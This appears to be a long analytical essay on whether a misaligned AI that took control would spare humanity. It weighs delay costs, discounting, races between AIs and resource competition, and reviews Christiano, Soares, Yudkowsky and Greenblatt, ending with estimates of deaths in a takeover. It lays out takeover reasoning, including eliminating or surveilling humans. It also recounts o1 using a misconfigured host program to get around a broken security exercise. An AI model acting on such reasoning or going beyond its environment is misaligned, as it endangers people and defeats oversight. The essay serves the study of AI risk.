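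These fractions still amount to many stars. On the middle estimate of the endowment, a month's delay would lose six billion stars, or about three-quarters of a star for every person alive. An AI that measures losses as a fraction of its wealth would find this trivial, but one that compares saving humans with everything it could do with six billion stars might not.

Two other factors could increase the loss from delay. While the AI waits, the light of stars it will eventually reach goes unused. If it values that light, the yearly loss rises by a third, from 3/r to 4/r. Alien civilizations would matter more. If they were about a billion light years apart, expanded at close to the speed of light and kept whatever they reached first, a year's delay would lose the AI roughly three billionths of what it could otherwise have reached. A month's delay would still lose it less than a billionth.

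An AI might also be able to protect humans without delaying its expansion into space. According to Ord, a civilization should be willing to wait a year if that would make its spacecraft even one part in five billion faster. A patient AI might therefore spend years testing its probes before launching any, and protecting humans during that time would not postpone the launch unless it slowed the tests.

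### How long the AI would have to wait

Christiano thought that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI by closer to a month than a year. A month's delay would mean a fractional loss of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is near the middle of his range. Greenblatt guesses that moving more of the growth into space would cause a delay of under three years, and probably under one. A three-year delay would mean a loss of 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so his estimate of less than a billionth is consistent with the cosmology. The uncertain part is the length of the delay, which neither derives in detail.

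Heat is one reason the AI would have to slow down. Every conversion of energy produces waste heat, and *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses simple models to study how this limits a planet's habitability. Fusion plants that produced 1% as much power as Earth receives in sunlight would warm the planet by about 0.7 °C. That much power is about 140 times what humanity uses, by Ord's figure. At 10%, the warming would be about 7 °C. An industry that began at humanity's present energy use and doubled every month would reach the 10% level in less than a year.

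An AI that didn't care about the planet could keep building past this point. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that it could boil off the oceans as coolant and turn Earth's matter into probes. Boiling all the oceans would absorb as much heat as Earth receives from the Sun in almost 700 years. That would greatly help industry on the ground, but a complete Dyson swarm would handle the same amount of energy every ten seconds.

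A simple model gives the time an AI would lose by sparing Earth. Suppose its industry doubles every T years, and sparing Earth means it enters space with a tenth of the industry it would otherwise have had. It then needs 3.3 more doublings to catch up, which takes 3.3 × T years. If industry doubles every month, the AI loses a little over three months. If it doubles every year, the AI loses 3.3 years, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the endowment. If it doubles every five years, the AI loses almost 17 years, or 3 × 10⁻⁹ of the endowment.

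Greenblatt's figures for an intact Earth therefore depend on industry growing very fast, or on protection of the planet not slowing it much. The figures for shelters depend less on this, because the AI only has to stop for as long as it takes to move people in. But even in the model's slowest case, a patient AI loses very little.

### If the AI is impatient

These figures all assume that the AI values a galaxy it reaches in ten billion years as much as one it could use today. If it discounts the future, a delay reduces the value of everything it will ever get. At a discount rate of 5% a year, postponing everything by a month reduces that value by about 5% / 12, or 0.4%, which is some 270 million times the loss to an AI that doesn't discount.

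| Delay | No discounting | Discount rate of one in a million a year | Discount rate of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.01% |
| One month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.4% |
| One year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 5% |

Even a very low discount rate makes a large difference. The rate has to be below about one part in 80 million a year for a month's delay to reduce value by less than a billionth. An AI with a rate at that limit would still give benefits 50 million years away more than half the weight of benefits today.

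The size of the endowment matters little to an impatient AI. Suppose its probes travel at half the speed of light and there is one star for every 250 cubic light years, as near the Sun. At a discount rate of 5% a year, all the stars it could ever reach are worth about as much to it as a hundred stars it could use immediately. Other galaxies add practically nothing, so even billions of them give the AI no reason to disregard the loss of a month.

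An AI could also act impatiently without caring less about the future. Until it has spread beyond the solar system, a single disaster might destroy it. If the yearly chance of that is one in a million, an extra month of exposure means an expected loss of about 8 × 10⁻⁸, the same as in the middle column and more than 5,000 times the loss from receding galaxies. Hurrying might create new dangers, which the AI would have to weigh against the risk of waiting.

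Greenblatt replies that most kinds of impatience would make an AI less likely to seize power. The resources it gained might have lost much of their value to it by the time it succeeded, so it would have more reason to accept a deal from humans. Suppose seizing power would take ten years. At a discount rate of 50% a year, gaining everything then would be worth only 1.7% as much to the AI as having everything today, so it would prefer a deal that gave it 2% now and left humans the other 98%.

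This works less well at moderate discount rates. At 5%, a prize ten years away keeps 61% of its value. An AI certain to win would turn down any offer worth less than that, and after winning it would still lose 0.4% of the value by waiting a month to save humans. If seizing power took one year, even an AI with a 50% discount rate would keep two-thirds of the value. An AI can therefore be patient enough to want control and still lose a non-negligible share of the value by delaying to spare humans.

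Impatience matters less if the AI has quicker ways to keep people alive. Christiano notes that it could leave them in unpleasant conditions for a while, or freeze them and revive them later. Either option would delay its industry less than protecting the whole planet would, but would give humans much less than the intact Earth that the argument from abundance seems to imply. Competition could have a similar effect to impatience, because an AI racing against others might lose far more than a few distant galaxies by pausing.

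### Living things as fuel and humans as a threat

Soares argues that an AI indifferent to humans would have reasons to kill them even though the rest of the universe is large. One is that living things contain energy. He estimates from memory that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. The AI could use both this energy and the Sun's. By burning the biosphere early, it might think or build faster and so reach more galaxies.

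By his figure, the whole biosphere stores at most about as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in ten days. That could run human industry at its present level for almost 400 years, so it is a large store for an AI just starting out. But an AI that could already collect all the sunlight reaching Earth would save at most ten days by burning the biosphere, a gain of about 5 × 10⁻¹² of the endowment. A complete Dyson swarm would collect the same energy in less than a thousandth of a second. Christiano calls the gain a rounding error compared with the delay from keeping Earth livable.

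Soares also points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take humans apart than to watch them well enough to stop them. Watching them would take little power, though. Ten digital guards per person, each as efficient as a human brain, would need 1.6 trillion watts in total, about one part in 100,000 of the sunlight that Earth receives.

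The larger expected loss comes from the risk that the guards fail. If letting humans live gave them a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's plans, the AI would lose a millionth of what it expected to get, far more than it would lose from a month's delay. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion while using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He gives no detailed argument for this, and it is hard to know what could go wrong at odds that small. An AI still fighting for control would find safety much harder to achieve, and if sparing people lowered its chance of winning by even 0.1%, it would lose an expected 0.1% of everything.

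The danger from humans would shrink as the AI spread. Once its probes were travelling at close to the speed of light, nothing people launched later could overtake them, and a rival built on Earth could threaten only what the AI still held nearby. The AI would therefore need its tightest controls on people before and during the first launches, and could relax them later with little risk to its more distant holdings.

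## Competition for energy and matter near the Sun

A lone AI loses almost nothing by leaving humans a share of resources, because that share is small compared with the billions of galaxies it could eventually use. But reaching those galaxies will take billions of years. People need food, power and room now, and the AI's first factories will need power and room in the same place.

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, has argued that AIs with aims unlike ours would more likely negotiate with humans than fight them, and that humans might do well even with a very small share. A critic replied in 2025 that a share as small as 0.01% would be far too little if the division happened now. Bangladesh, the most crowded large country, has about 1,300 people per square kilometre. At that density, eight billion people would need about 6 million square kilometres, or 4% of all land (nearly 6% of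 land excluding ice and barren ground). With 0.01% of the land, each person would have less than two square metres.

Raw materials pose a similar problem. People already use nearly everything that mines, farms and forests produce, so AIs could get large amounts soon only by raising output very quickly or taking materials from someone else.

### When a billionth becomes enough

World energy use in 2022 averaged about 20 trillion watts, based on a figure that Balbi and Lingam cite. If people keep using that much while the combined energy use of humans and AIs doubles n times from that level, the share people need falls to 2⁻ⁿ of the total.

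| Total power in use | Doublings from today | Share that keeps people at today's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹³ watts (today) | 0 | 100% |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts (1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs) | 6 | 1.7% |
| 2 × 10²² watts (0.005% of the Sun's output) | 30 | One billionth |
| 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts (all of the Sun's output) | 44 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A billionth of the total becomes enough only after 30 doublings. That takes about 600 years at a growth rate of 3.5% a year, or two and a half years if industry doubles every month. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson extrapolates from the shifts to farming and to industry, and suggests that after another such shift the economy might double every two weeks. Thirty doublings would then take 14 months.

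Until then, humans need a share of resources large enough for an AI to notice. How much the two compete depends on how easily the AI can use other resources instead.

### Land, electricity and chips

AIs' machines don't need fertile soil or a mild climate, so AIs could build in deserts or at sea instead of on farmland or in towns. They would compete with people mainly for sites that already have power lines, cooling water and roads.

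Electricity is harder to replace, and people already compete with data centres for it. Data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but more than a fifth of Ireland's. In the early 2020s, Ireland's grid operator largely stopped offering them new connections around Dublin. New power stations and lines can relieve such shortages, but they take years to build.

AIs could also outbid people. Suppose a computer that draws one kilowatt does work worth $1 an hour. Its owner could pay up to $1 per kilowatt-hour, ten times the ten-cent price used earlier, without losing money on the electricity. Households that couldn't match that price would have to cut back, even though nobody meant to harm them.

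AIs run on chips and at first have no substitute for them. People need far fewer chips, but hospitals, banks and power grids would soon fail without replacement chips. A few factories make nearly all the advanced chips, and AIs would want their whole output until they had built more factories.

### Earth's capacity to shed heat

AIs could build their own power stations, but the waste heat would warm the planet. Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and the rate rises with the fourth power of its temperature. To radiate 1% more, the surface has to warm by about a quarter of 1%. With an average temperature T of 288 kelvin, the warming is

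ΔT ≈ (T / 4) × 1% ≈ 0.7 °C

The waste heat that causes this warming is about 2.4 watts per square metre, or 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. That is nearly as much as the 2.7 watts that human greenhouse gases now add. Today's waste heat is about 0.04 watts per square metre, so industry can double about six times before its waste heat reaches that level.

The formula probably underestimates warming. Balbi and Lingam applied it to industrial regions that give off 1.2 watts per square metre and got 0.36 °C, while more detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. They also calculate that growth in energy use of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. That growth amounts to about 14 doublings, which an industry that doubled every month would complete in little more than a year.

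Solar panels on the ground add less heat, since much of the light they collect would have warmed the planet anyway, but they take up land. Power imported from space still ends up as heat on Earth.

An AI can move its machines off the planet, where they can radiate heat into the cold sky and add radiators as needed, but people who want to stay on Earth don't have that option. Every watt of heat that AIs release on Earth uses up part of a limit they share with humans, and AIs that didn't care about the climate could exceed it.

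### Orbits, the Moon and the asteroids

Some companies already want to move computing into space. One is Starcloud, which plans data centres in orbit. Its head, Philip Johnston, says in Murphy's interview series *Forecast 2050* that computing will drive the space economy more than anything else, perhaps by a factor of 100. He also likes the idea of making solar cells and chips on the Moon. Johnston has a commercial interest in the forecast.

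Low orbits allow fast communication with the ground, and people use them for internet access, weather forecasting and observing the Earth. They are also crowded enough that collisions are a danger. AIs that didn't need to exchange signals quickly with Earth could use higher orbits or circle the Sun instead.

The Moon has plenty of rock, but its best sites for settlement are scarce. Some peaks near its poles are sunlit almost all the time and may lie close to craters that sunlight never reaches, which could hold ice. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (2016) estimates that these peaks make up about a hundredth of a billionth of the Moon's surface. This is less than 400 square metres, so a single country or company could occupy them all. The peaks would matter most to the first settlers, because later ones could collect sunlight in orbit.

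The law does little to prevent such a grab. According to *Moonsteading*, a 2026 blog post, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but governments widely accept that whoever extracts a resource owns it. The post predicts that governments will next tolerate exclusive zones around mining sites. It supports a proposal for an international Lunar Development Authority, led by the United States, which would survey the land and set standards before private tenants arrived.

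Asteroids offer much more material. Elvis and Milligan (2019) report in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* that an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known iron ore reserves. Yet a space economy growing 3.5% a year would be using an eighth of the solar system's accessible material after 400 years, or 20 doublings, and would need all of it 60 years later, after three more doublings. If industry doubled every month, it would reach the first point in 20 months and the second three months later.

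### Mercury and the Sun

AIs would need a Dyson swarm to power an industry much larger than Earth could support. The amount of matter required would depend on what they put in it. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) contrasts habitats, which need walls weighing about 1,000 kilograms per square metre, with solar collectors, which can be far thinner. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would have an area of about 4 × 10²² square metres. It would weigh as much as seven Earths if made of habitats, but only an eighth of Mercury's mass would be needed for collectors of one kilogram per square metre.

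Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that machines could take Mercury apart in 31 years. The first solar collectors would power the digging for the next ones, so the work would speed up, and most of the planet would disappear in the last four years. People on Earth would notice little until those final years, when the sky would darken quickly unless the builders left gaps for sunlight to reach Earth. The calculation leaves out refining the ore, which could slow the project.

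Losing Mercury would matter little to people, since nobody lives there, but it would matter more to AIs. It is the closest planet to the Sun and has weak gravity, and the whole asteroid belt has less than 1% of its mass, so several AIs might want it at the same time. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, thinks whoever starts a Dyson swarm first would have a high chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else.

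Another commenter doubts that this requires space, because industry on Earth could still grow by many orders of magnitude and one actor might pull ahead here first. But energy use on Earth can grow only about 60-fold before the heat it releases warms the planet by another 0.7 °C. More efficient machines could do more with each watt, but AIs that wanted much more energy would have to go into space or make Earth dangerously hot.

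The Sun's mass is a more valuable resource than its light. In 2025 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that advanced AI would probably turn at least half of the Sun into computers and other machines within 10,000 years. A computer's mass limits how fast it can run and how much it can store, and nearly all the mass within four light years is in the Sun. *Type III Societies* mentions one way to extract this mass, by reflecting sunlight back onto the Sun until its outer layers heat up and escape.

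Taking the whole Sun apart in 10,000 years would be very hard. Overcoming its gravity takes as much energy as the Sun radiates in tens of millions of years, though the Sun already contains about half of that energy as heat. Reactors could supply the rest by fusing some of the extracted hydrogen, but to finish in time they would have to release energy at least a thousand times as fast as the Sun does.

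The AIs could also start with another star. The nearest is 4.25 light years away, so travelling there might delay them by only a few years or decades. People who live under natural sunlight have no alternative to the Sun. As with Earth, AIs have a better substitute than people do, but how much the delay matters to them depends on whether they have rivals.

### What a pause loses in a race

A lone AI that pauses for a month loses only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable galaxies, but an AI with rivals may lose more, because they can take resources it has not yet claimed.

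Suppose several AIs have industries of equal size that double every T months. If one of them stops growing for d months, its size relative to each of the others falls to

2^(−d / T)

With a doubling time of one month, a month's pause halves the AI's size relative to its rivals, and a year's pause leaves it at 1/4,096 of the size of each. The table shows this loss at different growth rates. The last column uses the doubling time that Hanson gives for the economy since the Industrial Revolution.

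| Length of pause | Doubling every month | Doubling every year | Doubling every 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| One month | 50% | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| One year | 99.98% | 50% | 4.5% |

Losing half is more than 30 billion times as bad as losing a fraction of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Fast growth makes generosity easier for a lone AI, because it soon makes up lost time, but harder for an AI in a race.

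An AI that gives resources to humans early also gives up the growth those resources would have produced. A one-gigawatt power station left to humans at the start could have become a billion gigawatts of capacity after thirty doublings. An AI that gives humans a tenth of its industry in the first month ends up about a tenth smaller than it would have been, however large the total becomes.

It also wouldn't be enough for most AIs to care about humans. If nine out of ten equal AIs paused their growth for a year to protect people on Earth, while the tenth kept doubling its industry every month, the tenth would end the year with 99.8% of all industry.

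Whether an early lead lasts depends on what happens when growth slows. If two AIs kept doubling every month until they had used up the solar system, the one that had paused for a month would hold a third of it instead of half. The effect on more distant resources could be greater. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) considers two groups that set out from the same place with equally good technology. The richer group can send probes to the same targets and use its extra energy to make them faster, so it gets everything unless the other group surprises it. The poorer group could concentrate on fewer targets, but a well-informed rival could do the same. The poorer group does better once probes approach the highest speed they can survive, because extra energy then adds very little speed.

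A group that cedes nearby resources to a rival can lose distant ones too. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system launches at once for a target 200 light years away and arrives in 240 years. The weaker group would need 361 years if it also left at once, but it can arrive in as little as 214 years by first settling nearby stars and using their resources for a faster launch. The stronger group could have prevented this by taking those stars itself.

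But a late start matters less over very long distances. If an AI still had the resources to build slightly faster probes after its pause, they could overtake rival probes that had left a year earlier.

### Can generous colonizers keep up?

Hanson gave a gloomy account of such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He assumed that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems, so whoever reaches a system first gets it. He also assumed that colonists have different aims and that the race lasts long enough for the fastest to dominate the frontier. Under these assumptions, anyone who stops to do something else falls behind, and others claim the systems ahead.

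In Hanson's model, the colonists at the front put everything into going faster. Each colony grows as fast as it can, then launches its resources as new probes, of which only one on average survives to found another colony. Even those who fall behind keep trying to catch up instead of building anything lasting. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on. If AIs had to behave like this, an AI that left humans anything it could use to go faster would fall behind.

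Carl Shulman replied in 2012 by imagining a contest between two civilizations, the Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with happy lives, and the Locusts, who only want to spread. He argued that the Eudaimonians could keep up by spreading just as aggressively and turning to welfare once there was nothing left to claim. Their probes would need to carry extra instructions for what to do afterwards, which he guessed might add a billionth to the stored data and slow the probes by a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years.

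The reachable universe is finite, so the race ends before that disadvantage matters, though it would eventually be decisive in an endless universe. Shulman added that computers can check copies of their data against one another, so probes can keep their original aims much more easily than living things can avoid mutations.

Hanson agreed that this could work for colonists with enough foresight and self-control. In his 2008 chapter he also accepted that colonists could divert a tiny fraction of resources in places far behind the front and still stay competitive for a long time. Even a few settlers who stayed behind could turn an abandoned region into a lively one.

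Sandberg is also less pessimistic than Hanson. Selection needs many generations, and Hanson's colonists go through many because they spread by short trips. If probes can fly straight to distant galaxies, there are few generations, and powering the probes takes only a small part of the resources they reach. Sandberg still warns that bad initial rules could lead to enormous waste, because nobody could correct them once the colonies had lost contact.

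Shulman's argument about the galaxies seems stronger to me than Hanson's, mainly because the reachable universe is finite. But it relies on the AI postponing generosity until the race is over. An AI can leave a distant galaxy untouched for billions of years and then fill it with happy people, whereas people on Earth need air, food and a tolerable climate throughout the race. Scanning or freezing them would slow a competing AI less than keeping Earth intact, which requires giving something up early, when it matters most.

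### What an agreement among AIs would have to do

If all the AIs agreed to pause for the same month, none would lose ground to the others. Each would lose only the galaxies that receded out of reach in that time, as a lone AI would. They could also avoid losing ground to each other by agreeing to set aside Earth, its sunlight and enough power for its people, with each AI contributing in proportion to its size. And they could agree in advance how to divide Mercury, the Sun and other stars, so that none gained by getting there first.

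The agreement would have to include every AI that could grow on its own, as well as any that people or AIs built later. It would also need fast inspections. An AI that doubled in size every month would be 17% larger after a week of secret growth. At that rate, if ten equal AIs agreed to pause and one kept growing, it would be as large as the other nine combined after just over three months.

An agreement among the AIs is easiest to enforce before anyone leaves the solar system, while signals between the inner planets take only minutes and anyone who breaks the agreement still has larger neighbours nearby. Hanson expects richer and more advanced pursuers to catch early breakaways only while growth near Earth remains rapid. In a mailing-list message of March 1998, Hanson wrote that the resources needed to catch escaping colonists rise roughly exponentially with their lead. The AIs would therefore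 need their agreement in place before the first fast probes left.

Elvis and Milligan give another reason to act early. They propose that while growth remains exponential, people should use no more than an eighth of the solar system's accessible material and leave the rest as wilderness. They think such a limit would be much easier to adopt before anyone had a stake in the resources it protects. AIs might likewise find it easier to exempt Earth before they had built mines or power stations here.

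The probes could carry the agreement's terms, as Shulman's probes carry instructions about welfare, and the extra data would hardly slow them. But the other AIs would have to inspect each probe before launch and be sure it would follow those terms after it was too far away to stop.

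## Whether low cost gives an AI a reason to be generous

The fourth premise is that AIs will grant humans whatever takes almost none of the AIs' resources. But people decline to buy cheap things every day because they don't want them, and an AI might likewise decline to give humans even a tiny share of its resources because it doesn't want to.

### The billionaire and the $77

Bernard Arnault could easily spare the $77.18 that Yudkowsky compares to Earth's sunlight, but he would still refuse if asked for it, because what he buys depends on what he wants as well as what he can afford. Even if he gave away his $170 billion at random, $77.18 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts. He could spend the money on far more things than that, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

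Yudkowsky doesn't deny that Arnault has done good, or that an AI which cared about people would spare them. He adds that if developers could make an AI care, the solar system wouldn't need to be large, because people need so little.

His point can be written as a simple condition. Let w be the weight an AI gives to people getting what they want, as a fraction of everything it cares about, and let c be the fraction of its other aims it loses by sparing them. The AI spares them if

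w > c × (1 − w), or roughly w > c

The lower the cost of generosity, the less an AI has to care about humans to be generous. A patient AI would accept a month's pause if it gave human interests a weight above 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, while an AI that discounts the future at 5% a year would need a weight of about 0.4%. An AI that gave human interests no weight would not accept the pause, however low the cost.

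### Why trade does not guarantee a living

An AI that didn't care about people might still trade with them. Under the law of comparative advantage, which economists have known for two centuries, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes 10 hot dogs in 6 hours and 15 buns in 4 hours, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each country wants 30 of both, then without trade Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

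The law assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive and keep their land. It doesn't ensure that their work is worth as much as the food they eat. If a machine can do a person's thinking with 20 watts, nobody will pay a human more than the price of those 20 watts, but a human body needs 100 watts of food. Crops turn at most about 1% of sunlight into food, so feeding one person takes about 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that are 20% efficient could use the same light to run 100 machine minds. An AI would therefore gain more by taking the farmland than by trading with the farmer, unless people had something to sell that it couldn't make or seize with fewer resources.

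Horses faced a similar problem when engines replaced them. They could still pull carts, but their work often earned less than their hay cost. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses are still around because some people like having them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, so people's fondness for horses preserved them at only a small fraction of their former numbers.

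### AIs that are content with little

An AI might run on a few gigawatts and leave the rest of the sunlight, just as many people stop working once they have enough money. Yudkowsky doubts that this would protect anyone for long, because a single ambitious superintelligence would be enough to use up the Sun's light. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another.

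He also thinks training makes AIs less easygoing. His example is o1, which OpenAI tested on computer-security exercises. In one exercise, the server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control program on the host machine, and used it to start a new copy of the server that printed out the secret o1 had been told to find. Yudkowsky argues that this persistence came from rewarding o1 for solving hard problems, and that companies will want more of it in AIs meant to cure diseases. The example is good evidence of persistence within a task, but weaker evidence about whether o1 would keep gathering resources after finishing one, because the exercise ended once it had the secret.

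A contented AI could also build a helper that isn't contented. Suppose the AI accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of achieving its modest goal. Building a helper that seizes every available resource for that goal would meet this standard, as would a gentler plan. The AI wouldn't have to build the helper, but its goal doesn't rule it out.

These arguments make it unlikely that most of the Sun's light would go unused for long, although contented superintelligences that arrived first might stop anyone from building ambitious ones. But even an AI that wanted nearly everything could spare people if it cared about them enough to set a little aside.

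### What people spend on nature and strangers

After fire damaged Notre-Dame in 2019, Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild the cathedral, nearly three million times the $77 in Yudkowsky's example. The pledge fits Yudkowsky's argument, since Arnault evidently wanted the cathedral rebuilt. But it also shows that a very rich person can want many things beyond his own comfort and spend large sums on them.

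The world spends over $100 billion a year on conserving nature, about a thousandth of everything it produces, and rich countries' governments have typically given about 0.3% of national income in foreign aid. Some of this spending is self-interested, because conservation protects fisheries and water supplies and aid can buy influence. Even if only a thousandth of the conservation money reflected concern for the animals themselves, that would be a millionth of world output, a thousand times the billionth that humans might need from an AI.

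People also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Christiano argues that people harm cows when they gain something significant by it, and wouldn't do so for an arbitrarily small gain. If an AI resembled people in this respect, humans would be fairly safe from a patient AI without rivals, since it would gain almost nothing by killing them, but in much more danger from one that was in a hurry or competing with rivals.

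Very small priorities can also be neglected. A billionth of a $50,000 income is a two-hundredth of a cent, and nobody makes payments that small, because deciding on one takes more effort than the money is worth. Greenblatt observes in his Redwood Research post that people and organizations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their other work. He thinks AIs running an enormous industrial expansion might be better at it. An AI could assign a few million copies of itself to look after humans with almost no effect on its other work.

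### Christiano's case for slight caring

Christiano replied in 2023, in a discussion of an essay by Soares, that an AI is fairly likely to care at least very slightly that existing humans get what they want, enough to devote perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of its resources to it. He considered only whether an AI would be so indifferent to people that it would rather use them for their atoms, and left aside AIs that hate people or want to do something to them.

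Christiano reasons from humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. He estimates that they would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on helping weaker creatures get what those creatures want. He asks what could justify being 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, which would mean caring at least a million times less than humans do.

Christiano's view relies partly on the idea that values tend to be messy. People care about many things at once, often inconsistently. If an AI does too, there are many chances for some small part of its values to concern the people around it. Yudkowsky uses a similar idea to reach a gloomier conclusion. He argues that among a hundred wants at least one will have no limit, so an AI will always have a use for more energy. Both could be right about the same AI. But any unlimited want would support Yudkowsky's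 conclusion, while Christiano's requires a want that concerns these particular people.

Training might make an AI more likely to want to be generous to humans. Developers train AIs on human writing, reward them for doing what people like, and expect them to appear kind. Christiano thinks these pressures are at least as likely to produce kindness as those that acted on human ancestors. A preference for giving humans a trillionth of the AI's resources would also affect its behaviour so little that training would exert almost no pressure to remove it.

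Critics reply that one species is very little evidence, and that people may be treating a human quirk as universal, like someone who likes ice cream and concludes that AIs will too. Christiano answers that any species about to build powerful AI would wonder whether it would be kind, so humans didn't choose the question because they happen to be kind themselves. Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents that may explain human kindness, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict what others will do. Christiano thinks a long list helps his case. If many separate causes each add a little kindness, other kinds of mind will probably have some causes of their own, and humans are less likely to be an extreme case than if their kindness came from one accident.

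The objection he finds most persuasive is that evolution shaped people's values when they were not very clever and has had little time to refine them since, whereas companies keep training AIs as the AIs get smarter. He thinks an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers kept putting it in situations where kindness was a serious handicap, but he doubts this would happen otherwise. He thinks the objections could lower the probability that an AI cares slightly about humans to 50% or somewhat less, but nowhere near zero. He still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, mainly through conflict and rapid industrialization.

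### Caring in a form that people would hate

Soares accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubts that it would care in that way. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings who understood friendship. He would then be acting out of concern for the fish without giving them what they want now.

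An AI's weak preferences could compete for resources or for the people themselves. Competition for resources is the smaller problem, because an AI with a billion weak preferences, each with a billionth of the total weight, could give each one a billionth of the cosmic endowment. But there is only one set of living humans. If the AI slightly prefers people as they are, but more strongly prefers people who never get angry, it can't satisfy both preferences with the same people, so it would change them even if leaving them alone took no resources. It could make altered copies and leave the originals alone, but only if it just wanted some people who never get angry to exist and didn't mind whether anyone else stayed the same.

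Yudkowsky and Soares give further examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book. Many people want to preserve nature, but if they had the power, they might remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that liked humans might likewise alter them. If it wanted free people to get what they want, it might grant every wish within a small energy budget, and humanity would end when someone wished for it to end. It might hold people permanently to the values of the 2020s, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to show how many forms slight caring could take, and they think AIs probably won't have any of them.

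Christiano thinks this makes ordinary kindness sound much harder than it is. Someone who wants to help others and finds that they hate the help will usually try something else. People don't want to die, and they can say so. An AI could learn that without a complete theory of human values, as long as it wanted to respect what people tell it. Another participant in the discussion asked why a helper who was unsure what to do couldn't just leave the others alone. That would work well for a distant planet, but on Earth an AI would have to hold back its own industry to leave people alone, so it would need to care enough to do that.

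Soares worried more about help that people would accept than about help they would reject at once. They might agree to each of a long series of changes and end up as something they would never have chosen at the start. He noted that many teenagers hold foolish philosophies, and that some would commit to them for life if they could. The exchange changed his mind a little. He came to think there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a random misaligned AI would warp people in some direction it preferred instead of killing them.

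Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a different doubt. A mind that thought hard about kindness might decide that it had no reason to favour beings who happen to exist over better ones it could create. Christiano replied that few people other than utilitarians are so impartial, and that he didn't expect most humans to become so on reflection. If an AI did reason this way, kindness might lead it to refuse humans even a small share of resources, because it could make happier beings out of the same matter.

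Christiano has a good answer to the worry that an AI would misunderstand people, since a superintelligence could work out what they meant. His answer is weaker against an AI that understands people perfectly but wants something else for them. The only evidence about how often that would happen comes from a single species.

### How many people would die

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt turns these considerations into probabilities. He leaves out cases in which AIs buy their power from humans through deals they go on to keep. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He also gives about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AIs were impatient, couldn't coordinate in an industrial race or never got around to acting on it. The chance that a motive exists and suffices is therefore

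0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about 70%. He also sees about a 30% chance that the AIs would care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on keeping people alive. That would overcome most of these obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to about 15%.

The 85% includes rewards from distant third parties. Aliens that an AI meets later might reward it for having spared humans. Powerful beings it never meets might do the same, if each side can predict what the other would do in return.

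Even an AI that would later spare everyone might kill many people while taking power, so Greenblatt estimates the dangers separately.

| Cause of death | Chance that it causes extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die, including the extinction cases |
| AIs that want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the extinction cases |
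| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

Together these give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the expected death toll to about 50% of everyone alive. He calls the subject very speculative.

A commenter on the Redwood Research post agreed with much of this reasoning but put the chance that an AI would have a small motive to spare people at 10–15% instead of 85%. If such a motive sufficed 80% of the time, as Greenblatt assumes, it would save people from industrial expansion in only about a tenth of takeovers. The commenter argued mainly that making an AI care about real people would require very successful training, and that developers who managed that would probably have prevented the takeover too. If an AI seizes power against its makers' wishes, their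 training has indeed partly failed, but training could fail to make an AI obedient and still leave it with some fondness for people.

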